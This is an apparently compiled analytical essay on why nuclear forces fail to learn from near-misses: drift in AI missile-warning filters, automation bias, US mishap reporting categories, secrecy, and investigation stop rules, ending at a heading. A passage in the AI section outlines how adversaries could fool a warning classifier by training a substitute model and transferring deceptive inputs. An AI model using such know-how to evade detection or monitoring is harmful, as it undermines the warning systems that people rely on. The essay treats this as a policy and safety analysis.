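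Model drift is hard to notice because no part of the system breaks. The usual equipment checks test whether the computer is running and the data are arriving, and a drifting filter would pass both. If engineers retrain the filter on tracks that crews have labelled, the next version will have the same blind spot, because crews label only what they see and a launch that the old filter removed never enters the new training data.

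Automation bias may also lead operators to stop looking for problems themselves. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, student volunteers monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that usually told them when something needed attention. Those with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to mention, while those without an aid responded to 97%. Mosier found similar errors among professional pilots. Horowitz and colleagues worry that the same bias could lead people to surrender their judgment to a warning system in a crisis.

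Distrust can also hide a fault. Crews who know that a filter handles one type of missile badly may keep the raw data open on another screen and check it themselves. This protects the country while those crews are on duty, but it also keeps failures off the system's record, so the engineers see no reason to change anything. When the crews rotate out, the knowledge may go with them. Aliyah Sharks avoided this by reporting the fault as well as working around it.

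### Using AI to find faults

AI could also make anomalies easier to notice. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation has improved safety in airliners and nuclear power plants, and expect well-designed systems to reduce accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis. They argue by analogy and offer no tests of warning systems. Most of their comparisons involve software with fixed rules, which performs well in predictable settings and often poorly in new ones. In 2019 they thought cautious government bureaucracies were unlikely to lead in adopting machine learning for nuclear operations. SciTec's claims about FORGE, if accurate, suggest that machine learning reached missile warning within about six years.

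The best test evidence for fault detection comes from spacecraft. In 2018 Kyle Hundman and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory trained neural networks to predict the readings that a satellite and the Mars rover *Curiosity* would send back, then flagged readings that differed too much from the prediction. The software found 84 of 105 known anomalies and raised 12 false alerts. This is useful to engineers who cannot watch thousands of channels at once, and a similar tool might catch a failing infrared sensor before it produced a false track. But the known anomalies came from reports that people had already written, so the test is weaker evidence that software can find faults everybody missed.

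Similar methods could help with drift. Software can compare incoming data with the training data and warn when the two no longer match. This can reveal a change before anyone knows whether the filter's answers have become worse, which is useful when there are no real attacks to test on. Someone would still have to work out whether the change matters.

Each of these tools adds alerts to a job that already has many. If most of the new alerts were trivial, crews could learn to dismiss them too. NASA's experience suggests that how crews respond depends partly on what leaders emphasize, since staff there recognized more near-misses when leaders stressed safety over other goals, such as efficiency. A warning command that bought AI mainly to reduce its crews' workload would be emphasizing efficiency instead.

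## Reporting: why incidents go unrecorded or are played down

Whether someone in a nuclear unit reports a fault depends on whether the rules treat it as reportable and whether that person thinks reporting is safe and worthwhile. The rules are easier to study because the US Air Force publishes many of its own, which also bind the Space Force. There is less evidence on motives because people who keep quiet leave few records.

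### The American flagwords

The armed forces sort nuclear mishaps with flagwords, short code names that identify the type of event to a command centre. The Department of the Air Force's *Weapons Safety Investigations and Reports* (2024), the current manual for both services, defines them as follows.

| Flagword | Events it covers | First safety report due |
|---|---|---|
| Nucflash | An accidental or unauthorized detonation, missile launch or aircraft flight that could create a risk of war | 24 hours |
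| Broken Arrow | An accident without that risk, such as a weapon that burns, leaks plutonium or has to be jettisoned | 24 hours |
| Empty Quiver | The loss, theft or seizure of a weapon | 24 hours |
| Bent Spear | A lesser incident, such as damage that needs major repair, or signs that someone has armed a weapon without authority | 24 hours |
| Faded Giant | A release of radiation, or exposure to it, above set doses | 24 hours |
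| Dull Sword | A safety deficiency that falls short of an accident or incident | 5 days |

The crash of a nuclear-armed bomber near Thule in 1968 was classed as a Broken Arrow. In August 2007 a bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear warheads that its crew did not know were on board, and the Air Force reported this as a Bent Spear. It would report a faulty hoist in a weapons store as a Dull Sword.

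Units report the more serious events twice. An operational report under Joint Staff rules goes to the National Military Command Center, usually by telephone and within minutes, so that leaders can act. Learning depends mainly on the safety report, which is slower and goes to the Air Force Safety Center to help prevent a recurrence.

A Dull Sword report starts much lower in the chain of command. At Sheppard Air Force Base, a training base in Texas, units have three working days to send the wing safety office a worksheet on any fault in nuclear-certified equipment that meets the criteria. A first message to the Safety Center is due within five days of notification and a final one within 30. Before then, a mechanic, a supervisor and a safety officer may each have had a chance to decide that the fault is not reportable.

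The size of the investigation depends on a second label, the mishap class, which reflects the cost of the damage and the severity of any injuries. For the worst class, the investigating board must include a Safety Center representative and technical experts, and its president must be a colonel or civilian equivalent from outside the wing. A single investigator can handle the lowest three classes. A Dull Sword that hurt nobody and broke nothing has no mishap class, so the rules do not require a board. This is a poor arrangement for learning from near-misses, because their lessons depend on how much harm they could have done.

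Publicity can also raise an incident's category. A perceived public hazard is enough to make an event a Broken Arrow, and an event can qualify as a Bent Spear because it might cause a bad public reaction. Wide news coverage is one of the criteria for the more serious kind of Faded Giant. These rules make sense for officials who have to answer questions from the press, but they don't raise the category of a close call that nobody outside the base saw.

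### Omissions that the rules allow

The Air Force exempts some anomalies from reporting so that the reports that matter are easier to find. Units need not file a Dull Sword report on a fault if the technical instructions already describe it and its repair, unless the unit's weapons safety manager wants one. They do not report false alarms from the intrusion sensors around weapons stores. They can also leave out a momentary lapse in the rule that two people must watch each other near critical components, if nobody could have tampered with anything.

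Each exemption is sensible for a single event but can hide a recurring problem. If a part fails every month and a crew replaces it according to procedure each time, the unit doesn't have to report any individual failure as a Dull Sword. Units must report a trend that could affect the safety of certified equipment, but someone has to search the maintenance records to find it.

The safety investigator chooses the flagword. Nobody may lower it without the Safety Center's agreement, which protects against a commander who wants an embarrassing event to look less serious. This rule doesn't protect the initial choice, however, and investigators should raise a flagword later only if the event needs an urgent response. An event found weeks later to have been much more dangerous than it looked could therefore keep its original flagword.

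The Department of the Air Force also restricts statistical comparisons between units, on the grounds that they can discourage accurate reporting. This is a good rule, because a wing with many Dull Swords may just be more candid than other wings. But comparing units is one of the few ways to spot a wing that reports suspiciously little. For Dull Swords, the restriction covers only publication, so the Safety Center could still compare wings privately and ask questions.

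The choice of category also affects what outsiders believe. In 1981 the Pentagon published a list of 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. The journalist Eric Schlosser later obtained documents that recorded at least 700 significant accidents and incidents, involving about 1,250 weapons, between 1950 and 1968 alone. Much of the gap exists because the list was meant to include only the most serious cases, and the documents are evidence that internal reporting often worked. But anyone who judged the risk from the published list would have greatly underestimated how often things went wrong.

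### Why people keep quiet

The best public evidence on motives comes from an inquiry into exam cheating. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to their monthly proficiency tests, some by text message. Criminal investigators had discovered the cheating while looking into illegal drug use. By the end of the month the Air Force had suspended 92 of the base's roughly 190 launch officers on suspicion of cheating or knowing about it.

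Most of the officers probably did not need to cheat to pass. The pass mark was 90%, and when the Air Force retested launch officers at all three of its missile bases, about 95% of them passed. Lieutenant General James Holmes, who led the inquiry, found that commanders used test scores to decide who should advance, so officers felt they had to score 100% every month. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James visited the bases and described a climate of fear in which even minor errors could bring harsh consequences. The Air Force removed nine commanders and switched the tests to pass/fail grading.

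Cheating in an exam is different from hiding a near-miss, so the inquiry is only indirect evidence about safety reports. It does show that outsiders discovered a breach of the rules only by accident, even though nearly half of a nuclear unit was later suspected of taking part in it or knowing about it. An officer who thinks a score of 95% will damage his career is also unlikely to report a mistake that nobody else saw. The main reason to doubt this comparison is that monthly test scores counted towards promotion, while a Dull Sword report about a broken part might not affect anyone's career.

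Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered wider reviews of the nuclear forces. The Independent Review Team visited six Navy and seven Air Force nuclear sites and heard from people at every level. In his summary of the reviews, Hagel criticized a culture of micromanagement and too many inspections. Inspections can uncover faults that a unit has not reported, but constant inspection can also discourage reporting by teaching units to value a clean record.

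Sagan described an older and more serious case at the same base. During the Cuban missile crisis, officers at Malmstrom who were rushing the first Minuteman missiles into service rigged the launch system so that they could fire the missiles on their own, in breach of the safety rules. According to Sagan, people at the base altered the evidence during the investigation after the crisis so that higher commanders would not find out. His account relies partly on what officers remembered many years later, so the details may be wrong. If it is broadly right, a historian working only from the official record would have missed the event.

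People report faults quickly when they cannot hide them. In October 2010 a launch centre in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles for most of an hour. According to DVIDS's *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say*, the centre had been trying to communicate in the wrong time slot. Security forces checked all 50 launch sites. Officials briefed President Barack Obama and told the public that the incident was not a significant breach of nuclear security. They may well have been right, because backup systems kept working, but officials would have an incentive to describe a worse event in the same way.

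Audits give some idea of how complete military safety data are. *Military Aviation Mishaps* (2018), by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found that the services' safety centres did not consistently collect relevant training data when investigating aircraft mishaps. This is a gap in the content of reports and does not show how many events went unreported. Aircraft crashes are among the hardest events to hide, so less visible events are probably recorded less well. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment Ground-Based Radars* (2016) might contain better evidence about the warning system itself, but it is classified.

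### Whether an AI error fits any category

The Air Force manual doesn't mention AI or machine learning, so an AI error would be reportable only if it met one of the general criteria. Some could apply. For example, units must file a Dull Sword report if they use uncertified software on a weapon system that requires certification, or if a fault in a command and control system falsely indicates that a weapon is arming or launching.

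A missile-warning filter probably falls outside these criteria. The Department of the Air Force defines a nuclear weapon system as the weapon, the means of delivering it and the equipment that supports them. A filter assesses the other side's missiles, so it could fail badly without giving a false reading about any American weapon. A commander can still require a Dull Sword report for any problem that affects nuclear safety, but he would have to know about the problem and see it as a weapons safety issue.

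The Joint Staff defines a Nucflash, the most urgent report in the system, more broadly than the Air Force's safety rules do. Its definition includes a missile-warning system's detection of unidentified objects, if the detection appears threatening and could create a risk of war. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of such detections. An AI component that produced a convincing false alarm could therefore trigger a Nucflash report. The definition would not cover a false track that a crew dismissed in ten seconds, or a real launch that the filter had removed.

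Those smaller errors matter to the crews who operate the warning system, and US Strategic Command has its own rules for them. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines the command's 2011 instruction on missile warning, which the Nautilus Institute, the research group he directs, obtained through a freedom of information request. Parts of the instruction are redacted, and a newer one may have replaced it. In the 2011 version, the command accepted that operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but can never eliminate the possibility of one.

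The instruction defines four kinds of reporting error for the theater system, which warns American forces abroad of shorter-range missiles. The rules for an attack on the United States may differ.

1. A false report is one that an operator releases about an event that did not happen or did not meet the criteria. The crew must cancel it at once and tell everyone on the warning conference.
2. A mission failure is a missile event that met the criteria but that no operator released.
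3. A double release gives one missile two track numbers, and the crew must cancel one of them.
4. Mistyping means putting an event in the wrong category, for example by reporting a theater missile as one that belongs to another warning mission. The crew must correct it and comment on the cause in the daily situation report.

An error by an AI component could fall under any of these headings. If a classifier mistook a short-range missile for a long-range one and the operator accepted its label, that would count as mistyping, and the crew would have to explain it that day. If a filter deleted a real launch and someone discovered it, that would count as a mission failure. But three of the definitions depend on what an operator released or failed to release, and the fourth depends on what the crew finally reported. Crews could therefore record an AI error as an operator's error unless they also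 had to name the component that produced it, which the published parts of the instruction do not require.

None of the headings covers an error that a person catches. If an AI component presents a false track and the operator rejects it, he releases nothing and there is no false report. These near-misses would be the most useful for improving the component, because they do no harm and happen more often than the errors that get through. Hayes points out that there are no public figures on how many events crews now detect and dismiss each day.

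The reporting rules are stricter for a loss of service. A theater warning unit whose capability changes for more than two minutes must immediately report the outage, its cause and the expected repair time. A classifier that loses accuracy while still running would not trigger this rule. Strategic Command could extend the rule by setting a minimum for accuracy as well as availability, but crews would then need a way to measure accuracy daily.

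The volume of launches would help with that. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles during an uneventful shift at Buckley. With two shifts a day, that is about 360 to 1,200 a month, far more than the five real events a month that Sodders's figures imply. A filter that wrongly removed one launch in a hundred would then lose four to 12 a month, enough for someone to find by checking the filter against other sensors. The software could make that comparison and file a report, so reporting would not depend on a person who might have reasons to keep quiet.

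Two national policies on military AI do little to fill the gap. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, governs autonomy in weapons. It requires realistic testing and, for some systems, approval by senior officials before development and again before use. It probably does not cover a filter that sorts tracks, because a filter is not a weapon. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader framework for AI in national security. It bound American agencies to the 2022 promise of human control, including over actions that inform a decision on nuclear use. It also required them to list their high-impact uses of AI every year and to keep monitoring those uses.

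The framework's present status is unclear. In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked the 2023 executive order it rested on and ordered a review of policies made under it. Even if the framework still applies, monitoring alone does not oblige a warning crew to record an error or tell the crew where to send the report, though it could help an agency find errors.

The missile force has a better model. In April 2026 Air Force Global Strike Command (2026), which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, reissued its rules for the software that targets and operates those missiles. The rules set requirements for reporting software deficiencies and name the offices that may have to deal with a problem, including the Safety Center and Strategic Command. The Space Force could write similar rules for AI in the warning chain. They would have to cover the contractor too, since a company that updates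 its software continuously could fix a fault before any crew had reported it.

### How missing reports hide a change

Even if AI errors had their own category, incomplete reporting would make it hard to tell whether a component was getting worse. In a hypothetical example, a warning classifier produces an average of four false tracks a year that reach senior officers. Its performance then declines, and the average doubles to eight. An analyst counts the reports each year and wants to raise an alert if performance has declined, with no more than a 5% chance of a false alert.

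If the false tracks occur independently and at a steady rate, their yearly number follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of four, the chance of eight or more in a year is just over 5% and the chance of nine or more is about 2%, so the analyst has to wait for nine. If the true average has risen to eight, the chance of nine or more in a year is only 41%, so the analyst is more likely than not to miss the doubling.

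Suppose that crews report only half of the false tracks. The analyst then sees an average of two a year before the change and four afterwards. The threshold falls to six, but the chance of reaching it after the change is only 21%.

| Reporting | Period | Expected reports before | Expected reports after | Reports needed for an alert | Chance of detecting the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 year | 4 | 8 | 9 | 41% |
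| Half | 1 year | 2 | 4 | 6 | 21% |
| All | 2 years | 8 | 16 | 14 | 73% |
| Half | 2 years | 4 | 8 | 9 | 41% |

A unit that reports only half of its false tracks needs two years to learn what a unit that reports them all would learn in one year, and an analyst could not be confident of noticing a problem in either case. The same applies to any rare event, whether or not AI is involved.

The table assumes that the reporting rate stays the same, but it may not. If crews get used to false tracks as they become more common, they might go from reporting all of them to reporting half. The expected number of reports would then stay at four while the actual number of false tracks doubled, and the chance of an alert would stay at 2%. Conversely, if a new commander persuaded a unit to report every false track instead of half, the count would rise from two to four with no change in the classifier, and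 there would be a 21% chance of a false alert. A commander who did not understand this might conclude that encouraging reports had made things worse.

Strategic Command already handles a similar problem for the weapons themselves through its 2020 instruction on testing nuclear weapon systems, which Hayes (2026) describes in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*. The services must run enough tests each year to detect a set amount of decline from the previous year, at a stated level of confidence. The exact thresholds are secret. If the services cannot run enough tests, they must ask for a waiver, estimate how large a decline they could still detect, and explain how they will reduce the risk. They also keep a database of the reasons for each test failure. Hayes argues that AI in nuclear command and control will need measures the instruction lacks, such as the reliability of algorithms.

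The same approach would suit a warning classifier, because engineers can choose how many recorded launches and known false tracks to retest it on each month. A few thousand test cases would reveal a doubling of the error rate much sooner than four or eight reports a year, and the result would not depend on whether people felt safe reporting mistakes. But the tests can include only the kinds of event already on record, so the organization would still depend on crews to report what they saw when a new missile or an unfamiliar natural signal appeared.

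## Secrecy: how lessons are kept from those who need them

A crew's honest report helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. It may never get from one desk in the warning chain to the next. The armed services may not pass it to the laboratories that design the weapons, and the military may keep it from civilian overseers or the public. These gaps harm learning in different ways, and the case for secrecy is much stronger for some than for others.

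### Inside the warning chain

During the Cuban missile crisis the American military hurriedly turned a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, towards Cuba to watch for missiles. Shortly before 9 a.m. on 28 October 1962, its operators told NORAD that a nuclear attack would strike Tampa, Florida, at 9:02, but no explosion occurred. According to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa*, the immediate cause of the false alarm was that a simulation tape was playing when a satellite appeared on the instruments.

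Sagan, who reconstructed the event in *The Limits of Safety*, also found that other radars that should have confirmed or contradicted Moorestown's report were out of operation, and that nobody had warned the operators that a satellite was due. The office that normally sent such notices had other work during the crisis. Secrecy was probably not to blame for the missing notice, since the operators were entitled to the information.

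Moorestown had already had a similar scare earlier in the crisis. According to JFKCountercoup (2012), an amateur history site that summarizes Sagan's research, crews there nearly misidentified an American test missile launched from Florida. The military then postponed such launches until the crisis ended. It learned quickly, but the change covered only missile tests, and the next scare involved a satellite.

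The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* describes how a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, mistook an object from space for a submarine-launched missile on 3 October 1979, leading officers to convene a threat assessment conference. It is unclear whether anyone at Mount Hebo knew of the similar incident at Moorestown 17 years earlier. Because of the long gap and the change of equipment, the resemblance is only weak evidence that the lesson was lost.

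### Between the services and the laboratories

The armed services handled nuclear weapons, but Sandia National Laboratories designed many of the parts that stop a weapon from going off by accident, so its engineers needed to know what went wrong in the field. In 1959 Carl Carlson, a young Sandia physicist, wrote a study of weapon safety using accident data he had to collect from services that the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) calls "recalcitrant". He recommended that the Defense Department set up a channel to pass information on all accidents and incidents to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for developing the weapons. The Archive could not say whether or when the department did so.

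Information about accidents did not always reach the engineers responsible for safety. Eric Schlosser obtained a Pentagon list of about 1,000 accidents and incidents between July 1957 and March 1967. In *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023), he said that Bob Peurifoy and Bill Stevens, Sandia's two leading safety engineers during the Cold War, had never seen the list until he showed it to them and had not heard of many of the events on it.

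According to Nextgov's *Q&A* (2013), the Pentagon had considered hundreds of nuclear weapons incidents too minor to mention to Sandia's safety officials. In one, corroded explosive bolts went off and blew the warhead off a Jupiter missile. In another, smoke poured from a warhead on a Nike missile after a short circuit. Sandia did have some information, since a 1970 report that it ordered counted the weapons involved in significant incidents and accidents. But engineers learn more from a specific fault, such as a corroded bolt, reported within the month than from a total compiled years later.

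Schlosser also found that in the 1950s the designers did not know the military was taking weapons out of bunkers and loading them onto aircraft for ground alert. A weapon on a moving aircraft faces different hazards from one in a bunker. The military, in turn, did not always know about safety problems the designers had found.

The problem was compartmentalization. An officer had to decide what an engineer needed to know, and that officer might not know which details mattered to a designer. Fear of spies does not explain the secrecy well, because the engineers held clearances and already knew the most sensitive facts about the weapons.

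Keeping separate records can make a recurring defect harder to notice. Suppose a defect appears six times a year on average, spread evenly over six bases, and engineers start looking for a common cause once they see three similar events in a year. If the events are independent, a given base has about an 8% chance of recording at least three, and the chance that at least one of the six does is 39%. If all six send their reports to one office, the chance that engineers there see at least three is 94%.

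The same rules restricted even a history written to preserve lessons. Stevens (2001) wrote *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* to explain to his successors why Sandia had made its choices on weapon safety, security and control. He drafted it for circulation within the nuclear weapons community at a low level of restriction, but reviewers found it too detailed. Sandia issued the full version at a higher classification, and Stevens prepared a shorter one for wider use. The Department of Energy then raised the shorter version to Secret as well.

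National Security Archive (2022) published a redacted copy of the history more than eight years after requesting it, and questioned whether the reclassification was justified. Specialists with the right clearance could still read the history, but secrecy kept its lessons from some people who might otherwise have come across them by chance, such as a young engineer in another programme.

### The switch at Goldsboro

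On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs of about 4 megatons each fell out. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a formerly secret review of one bomb's fall. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled out a pin that only the crew was supposed to remove. The bomb's generator then supplied power, pressure switches closed, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, another switch sent the signal to fire. Only the ready-safe switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit and had left on "safe", prevented a nuclear explosion.

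The ready-safe switch was an unreliable barrier. In a film made for Sandia's own staff, its engineers mentioned 30-some incidents in which the switch had operated inadvertently. On the second Goldsboro bomb, the impact turned the switch's indicator to "armed", but it also damaged the contacts, and the bomb was not close to detonating.

Sandia learned from the accident quickly. Its February 1961 report traced the sequence of events in both bombs and recommended promptly removing the lanyards that had pulled the pins. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara also knew of the danger. In 1963 he told a meeting of defence and diplomatic officials that "the slightest margin of chance" had averted a nuclear explosion.

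Outsiders had only an unofficial version. The physicist Ralph Lapp wrote in a popular book that the fall had set off five of the bomb's six safety mechanisms. In an October 1969 memorandum, Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, corrected several of Lapp's errors, including the size of the bomb, but agreed that a single switch had prevented a catastrophe. According to *USAF Nuclear Accidents prior to 1967* (Ladkin, 2013), Jones concluded that this type of bomb had not been safe enough for airborne alert, in which bombers patrolled with nuclear weapons on board. In a footnote he extended the conclusion to the bombs then in service.

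Schlosser obtained the memorandum through the Freedom of Information Act, and the *Guardian* published it in September 2013, nearly 44 years after Jones wrote it. The outline of the story was already public through Lapp's book and a 1983 statement by McNamara, which Vermont Public's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013) recalls. The government had acknowledged the accident but, as Illinois Public Media reports, never how close the bomb came to detonating. Wellerstein found that even after the release, some people online assumed that fears of an accidental explosion were exaggerated, but he could answer them with official confirmation, which Lapp's readers never had.

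It is harder to show that secrecy kept anyone from making the bombs safer. Jones wrote his memorandum after airborne alert ended in 1968. Department of Defense (1986) gives three reasons for ending it: accidents, particularly those at Palomares in Spain and at Thule; rising costs; and the arrival of missiles that could do part of the job. Those two crashes scattered plutonium on allied territory, which no government could have kept secret. Goldsboro brought the country closer to a nuclear explosion, but the flights continued for another seven years. The difference may be due to publicity or to the contamination itself.

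### What civilian overseers did not hear

On 17 May 2014 three airmen damaged a faulty Minuteman III missile while working on it in its silo near Peetz, Colorado. Repairs cost $1.8 million. Nobody was hurt, and the Air Force said there was no risk to the public. The Independent Review Team, which Hagel had ordered to examine the nuclear forces, was then about two weeks from reporting to him.

The Air Force did not tell the Pentagon review team about the mishap, according to an Associated Press report carried by CBS News, *Air Force withheld nuclear "mishap" from Pentagon team*. A spokesman said the accident was still under investigation when the team visited the missile bases. That was a fair reason to withhold findings, but the reviewers needed only to know that the accident had happened. They were studying training, equipment and morale, and could have asked their own questions.

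The Air Force completed its accident report and briefed Pentagon leaders and members of Congress in December 2015, about 19 months after the event. The following month it gave the Associated Press a short summary but classified the report itself, although its own policy requires the public release of accident board reports. Air Force Global Strike Command, however, says it classified further details "in accordance with Air Force policy". It also says the team chief was properly trained, but according to the summary he lacked the proficiency to foresee the consequences of his actions. Both could be true if the training was inadequate, which would be an important finding, but outsiders cannot check this without the report.

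Sharing within the missile force seems to have worked better. Global Strike Command says it strengthened the technical guidance, changed the training and told the other missile wings about the conditions behind the mishap. If so, the people most likely to repeat the error heard about it, even though those who might have asked whether it was part of a larger problem did not hear in time.

Schlosser told Nextgov that officials also kept safety problems with nuclear weapons from Congress for years. In April 1989 Peurifoy managed to raise them with Senator John Glenn only because Glenn happened to be visiting Sandia. Over the next two years, testimony by laboratory directors and reporting in the *Washington Post* helped force the Pentagon to act on a bomber-launched missile whose warhead had worried Sandia.

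### What the public may know

Before 2017, anyone could find out whether a nuclear base had passed its inspection. On 10 March 2017, the Joint Staff revised its inspection rules so that even a passing grade is classified and cannot be mentioned in a unit's awards (Federation of American Scientists, 2017). An Air Force spokesman said the aim was to avoid revealing possible vulnerabilities to adversaries. The Hill's *Pentagon withholding nuclear weapons inspection results* reports that the Pentagon was following a recommendation. The secrecy expert Steven Aftergood, quoted in The Daily Beast's *U.S. Now Hiding Nuclear-Inspection Results*, said officials were "acting like they have something to hide, and it's not national-security secrets."

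Ending the public release of inspection grades probably did little direct harm to learning, because commanders still see the grades and the Pentagon already withheld the detailed findings. It could help a little if units feel less pressure to keep a spotless public record. But the services decide the careers that depend on inspections, and everyone concerned there still knows the results. The main loss is that a run of failures no longer attracts attention from the press or from legislators outside the relevant committees.

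Britain has had a similar argument over the annual reports of the Ministry of Defence's internal nuclear safety regulator. For about a decade the ministry released versions of these reports, which journalists used to draw attention to problems such as a shortage of qualified nuclear engineers. In 2017 the ministry stopped, citing national security, and campaigners challenged the refusal under freedom of information law. The shortage shows why such disputes are difficult. Knowing about it could tell an adversary something about the strain on the submarine fleet, but Parliament also needs to know because it votes the money to train more engineers.

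In January 1961 a fighter on alert at Lakenheath, an American air base in England, accidentally dropped its fuel tanks as the pilot started the engines. The fuel ignited and flames engulfed the hydrogen bomb under the aircraft, but firefighters put out the fire before the bomb's explosives could detonate. Schlosser told Drollette that the American and British governments both denied the event. It is missing from the Pentagon's list of 32 accidents, which includes accidents involving several bombs that held no nuclear material.

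### Which facts the case for secrecy covers

Governments have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. Details of how a bomb fires could help another state build one or a thief get past its locks. Facts about force posture, meaning where weapons are and how ready they are, could help an enemy plan an attack. A government may also use secrecy to bargain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Blocks Declassification of 2018 Nuclear Stockpile* (2019) quotes an official who justified withholding the stockpile's size partly on the grounds that earlier openness had not made Russia more open.

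The case for secrecy is strongest before a weakness is repaired. A safety review of the Polaris A-3, a submarine-launched missile, found that a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with metal shields around the firing circuits and make the missile fly. Publishing this would have been reckless. Secrecy did not prevent learning in this case, because an official at the Atomic Energy Commission who had access to the review judged the Navy's proposed changes inadequate, and the Navy eventually had to make more expensive ones. Stevens, who later suffered from secrecy, argued for some of it in 1961. He thought weapon manuals gave too much information to too many readers, and wanted the military to print fewer details and distribute them less widely.

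These reasons fit some of the withheld facts much better than others.

| Withheld fact | Kept from | Best reason for secrecy | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of weapon incidents, 1957–67 | Sandia's safety engineers | Weapon design | Badly, since the engineers worked on the designs |
| How the Goldsboro bomb nearly fired | The public, until 2013 | Weapon design | Well while the bomb was in service, badly after its retirement in the 1960s |
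| The Lakenheath fire | The British and American public | Force posture | Well at the time, badly now |
| The Colorado mishap | The Independent Review Team | Exploitable weakness | Badly, since the team worked for the defense secretary |
| The Colorado accident report | The public | Exploitable weakness | Unclear, because the cause is secret too |
| Inspection grades | The public | Exploitable weakness | Weakly, since a grade does not identify a fault |

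Schlosser believes that officials often classify documents to spare their organizations embarrassment. The incidents he asked about were often half a century old and involved weapons that no longer exist, which supports his view. But his evidence is one-sided because he could read only what the government eventually released, and he could not judge how much of the rest should stay secret.

### What AI adds

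An engineer can investigate a faulty switch by taking it apart, but investigating an error by an AI component requires the sensor data it received, the exact software version, and its training data. In a warning system, all of these may be secret.

Classifying the training and test data is reasonable, because recordings of foreign launches reveal what American satellites can detect. But university researchers then cannot repeat the tests. Outsiders also cannot judge results such as the false-track filter's, because the number of real launches in its test is not public. The trained model may be sensitive too, since researchers have recovered pieces of training data from other kinds of AI model. A cautious security officer would therefore classify it at the same level as its data. Crews with lower clearances, or allies who share warning data, might then receive its output without being allowed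 to know when it is unreliable. Bomber crews were in much the same position when the designers of their bombs knew of faults that the Air Force did not.

Contractors such as Northrop Grumman and SciTec add commercial secrecy. Companies usually treat their models and training methods as trade secrets, and even an official with every clearance may have no right to see them unless the contract provides for it. No public information shows what the contracts for the false-track filter and FORGE require. Competitors also have little reason to tell each other which launches their software got wrong. The government could compare these failures only if it had the right to collect the data behind them and kept every version of the software, which contractors may update continuously.

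The hardest problem is that a description of how a classifier fails can also help an adversary deceive it. A neural network may rely on features of a track that a human analyst would consider unimportant, and an adversary who knew them could try to change how a missile looks to the sensors. Even without the model, attackers can train a substitute on similar data, find inputs that fool it, and often fool the original with the same inputs. A published failure would give them a starting point. The Goldsboro defect was much harder to exploit, because an enemy could not reach the switch.

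The danger of disclosing a filter's errors lies mostly in revealing their pattern. If a filter wrongly removes 1% of real launches at random, an attacker who fires ten missiles has almost no chance of hiding them all (0.01 to the tenth power). If it fails on every missile that burns in a particular way, and the attacker knows this, all ten could disappear. A government could therefore publish the overall error rate, the number of errors found each year and how long repairs took at much less risk than a description of the tracks that caused the errors. A single surprise missile is the exception, since a 1% chance of getting through unseen might matter to someone planning one.

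Repairing a faulty switch removes the reason to keep the fault secret. Retraining a classifier on the launches that fooled it does not fully remove that reason, because similar inputs may still work against the new version. An old failure report could therefore stay sensitive for as long as the Space Force uses related models, which gives officials a legitimate reason to withhold it and an excuse if it is embarrassing. Outsiders could not easily tell whether officials were protecting a weakness or hiding an embarrassment, and might learn of an error only through the press, as they did with an AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship.

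Warning crews are the hardest case. The filter handles one kind of missile poorly, and crews can compensate only if they know about it. But telling several hundred operators, who change jobs every few years, makes a leak more likely. A command that tells only the engineers protects the secret better, but its crews are left to trust the filter on the tracks where it is weakest.

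## Investigation: why inquiries stop at the operator

Once a near-miss is reported, investigators have to decide how far back to look for the cause. A technician may drop a part because he was tired, he may have been tired because his unit was short of staff, and the shortage may go back to a budget decision years earlier. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen called the point where investigators end the search their stop rule. He observed that they tend to stop when they reach a familiar cause they know how to remedy. An operator's mistake is a convenient place to stop because they can always recommend retraining, a new checklist or a dismissal.

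### What pulls an inquiry towards the operator

Hindsight makes the operator's mistake look more obvious than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who were told the outcome rated it as more likely than people who were not, even when he asked them to answer as if they had not known it. An investigator who knows that a missile flew will likewise find it hard to see a loose connector as one detail among many, as the crew did.

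Legal liability can also affect where an inquiry stops, because it is easier to defend a finding that one person broke a rule than a finding that the rule or the equipment was bad. Liability matters less in the American armed forces than in a company. Service members generally cannot sue their government over service-related injuries, and since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, manufacturers have usually avoided liability for military designs that the government approved in detail. Liability probably matters more when the harm crosses a border and a government has to explain itself to a neighbouring country.

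As Sagan warned, officers may also oversee an inquiry into something they approved themselves, and the people who built the system often advise them. Four cases from three countries allow a comparison, although two come from the American Air Force and the Soviet one relies largely on the memories of the man who was reprimanded.

### Damascus, Arkansas, 1980

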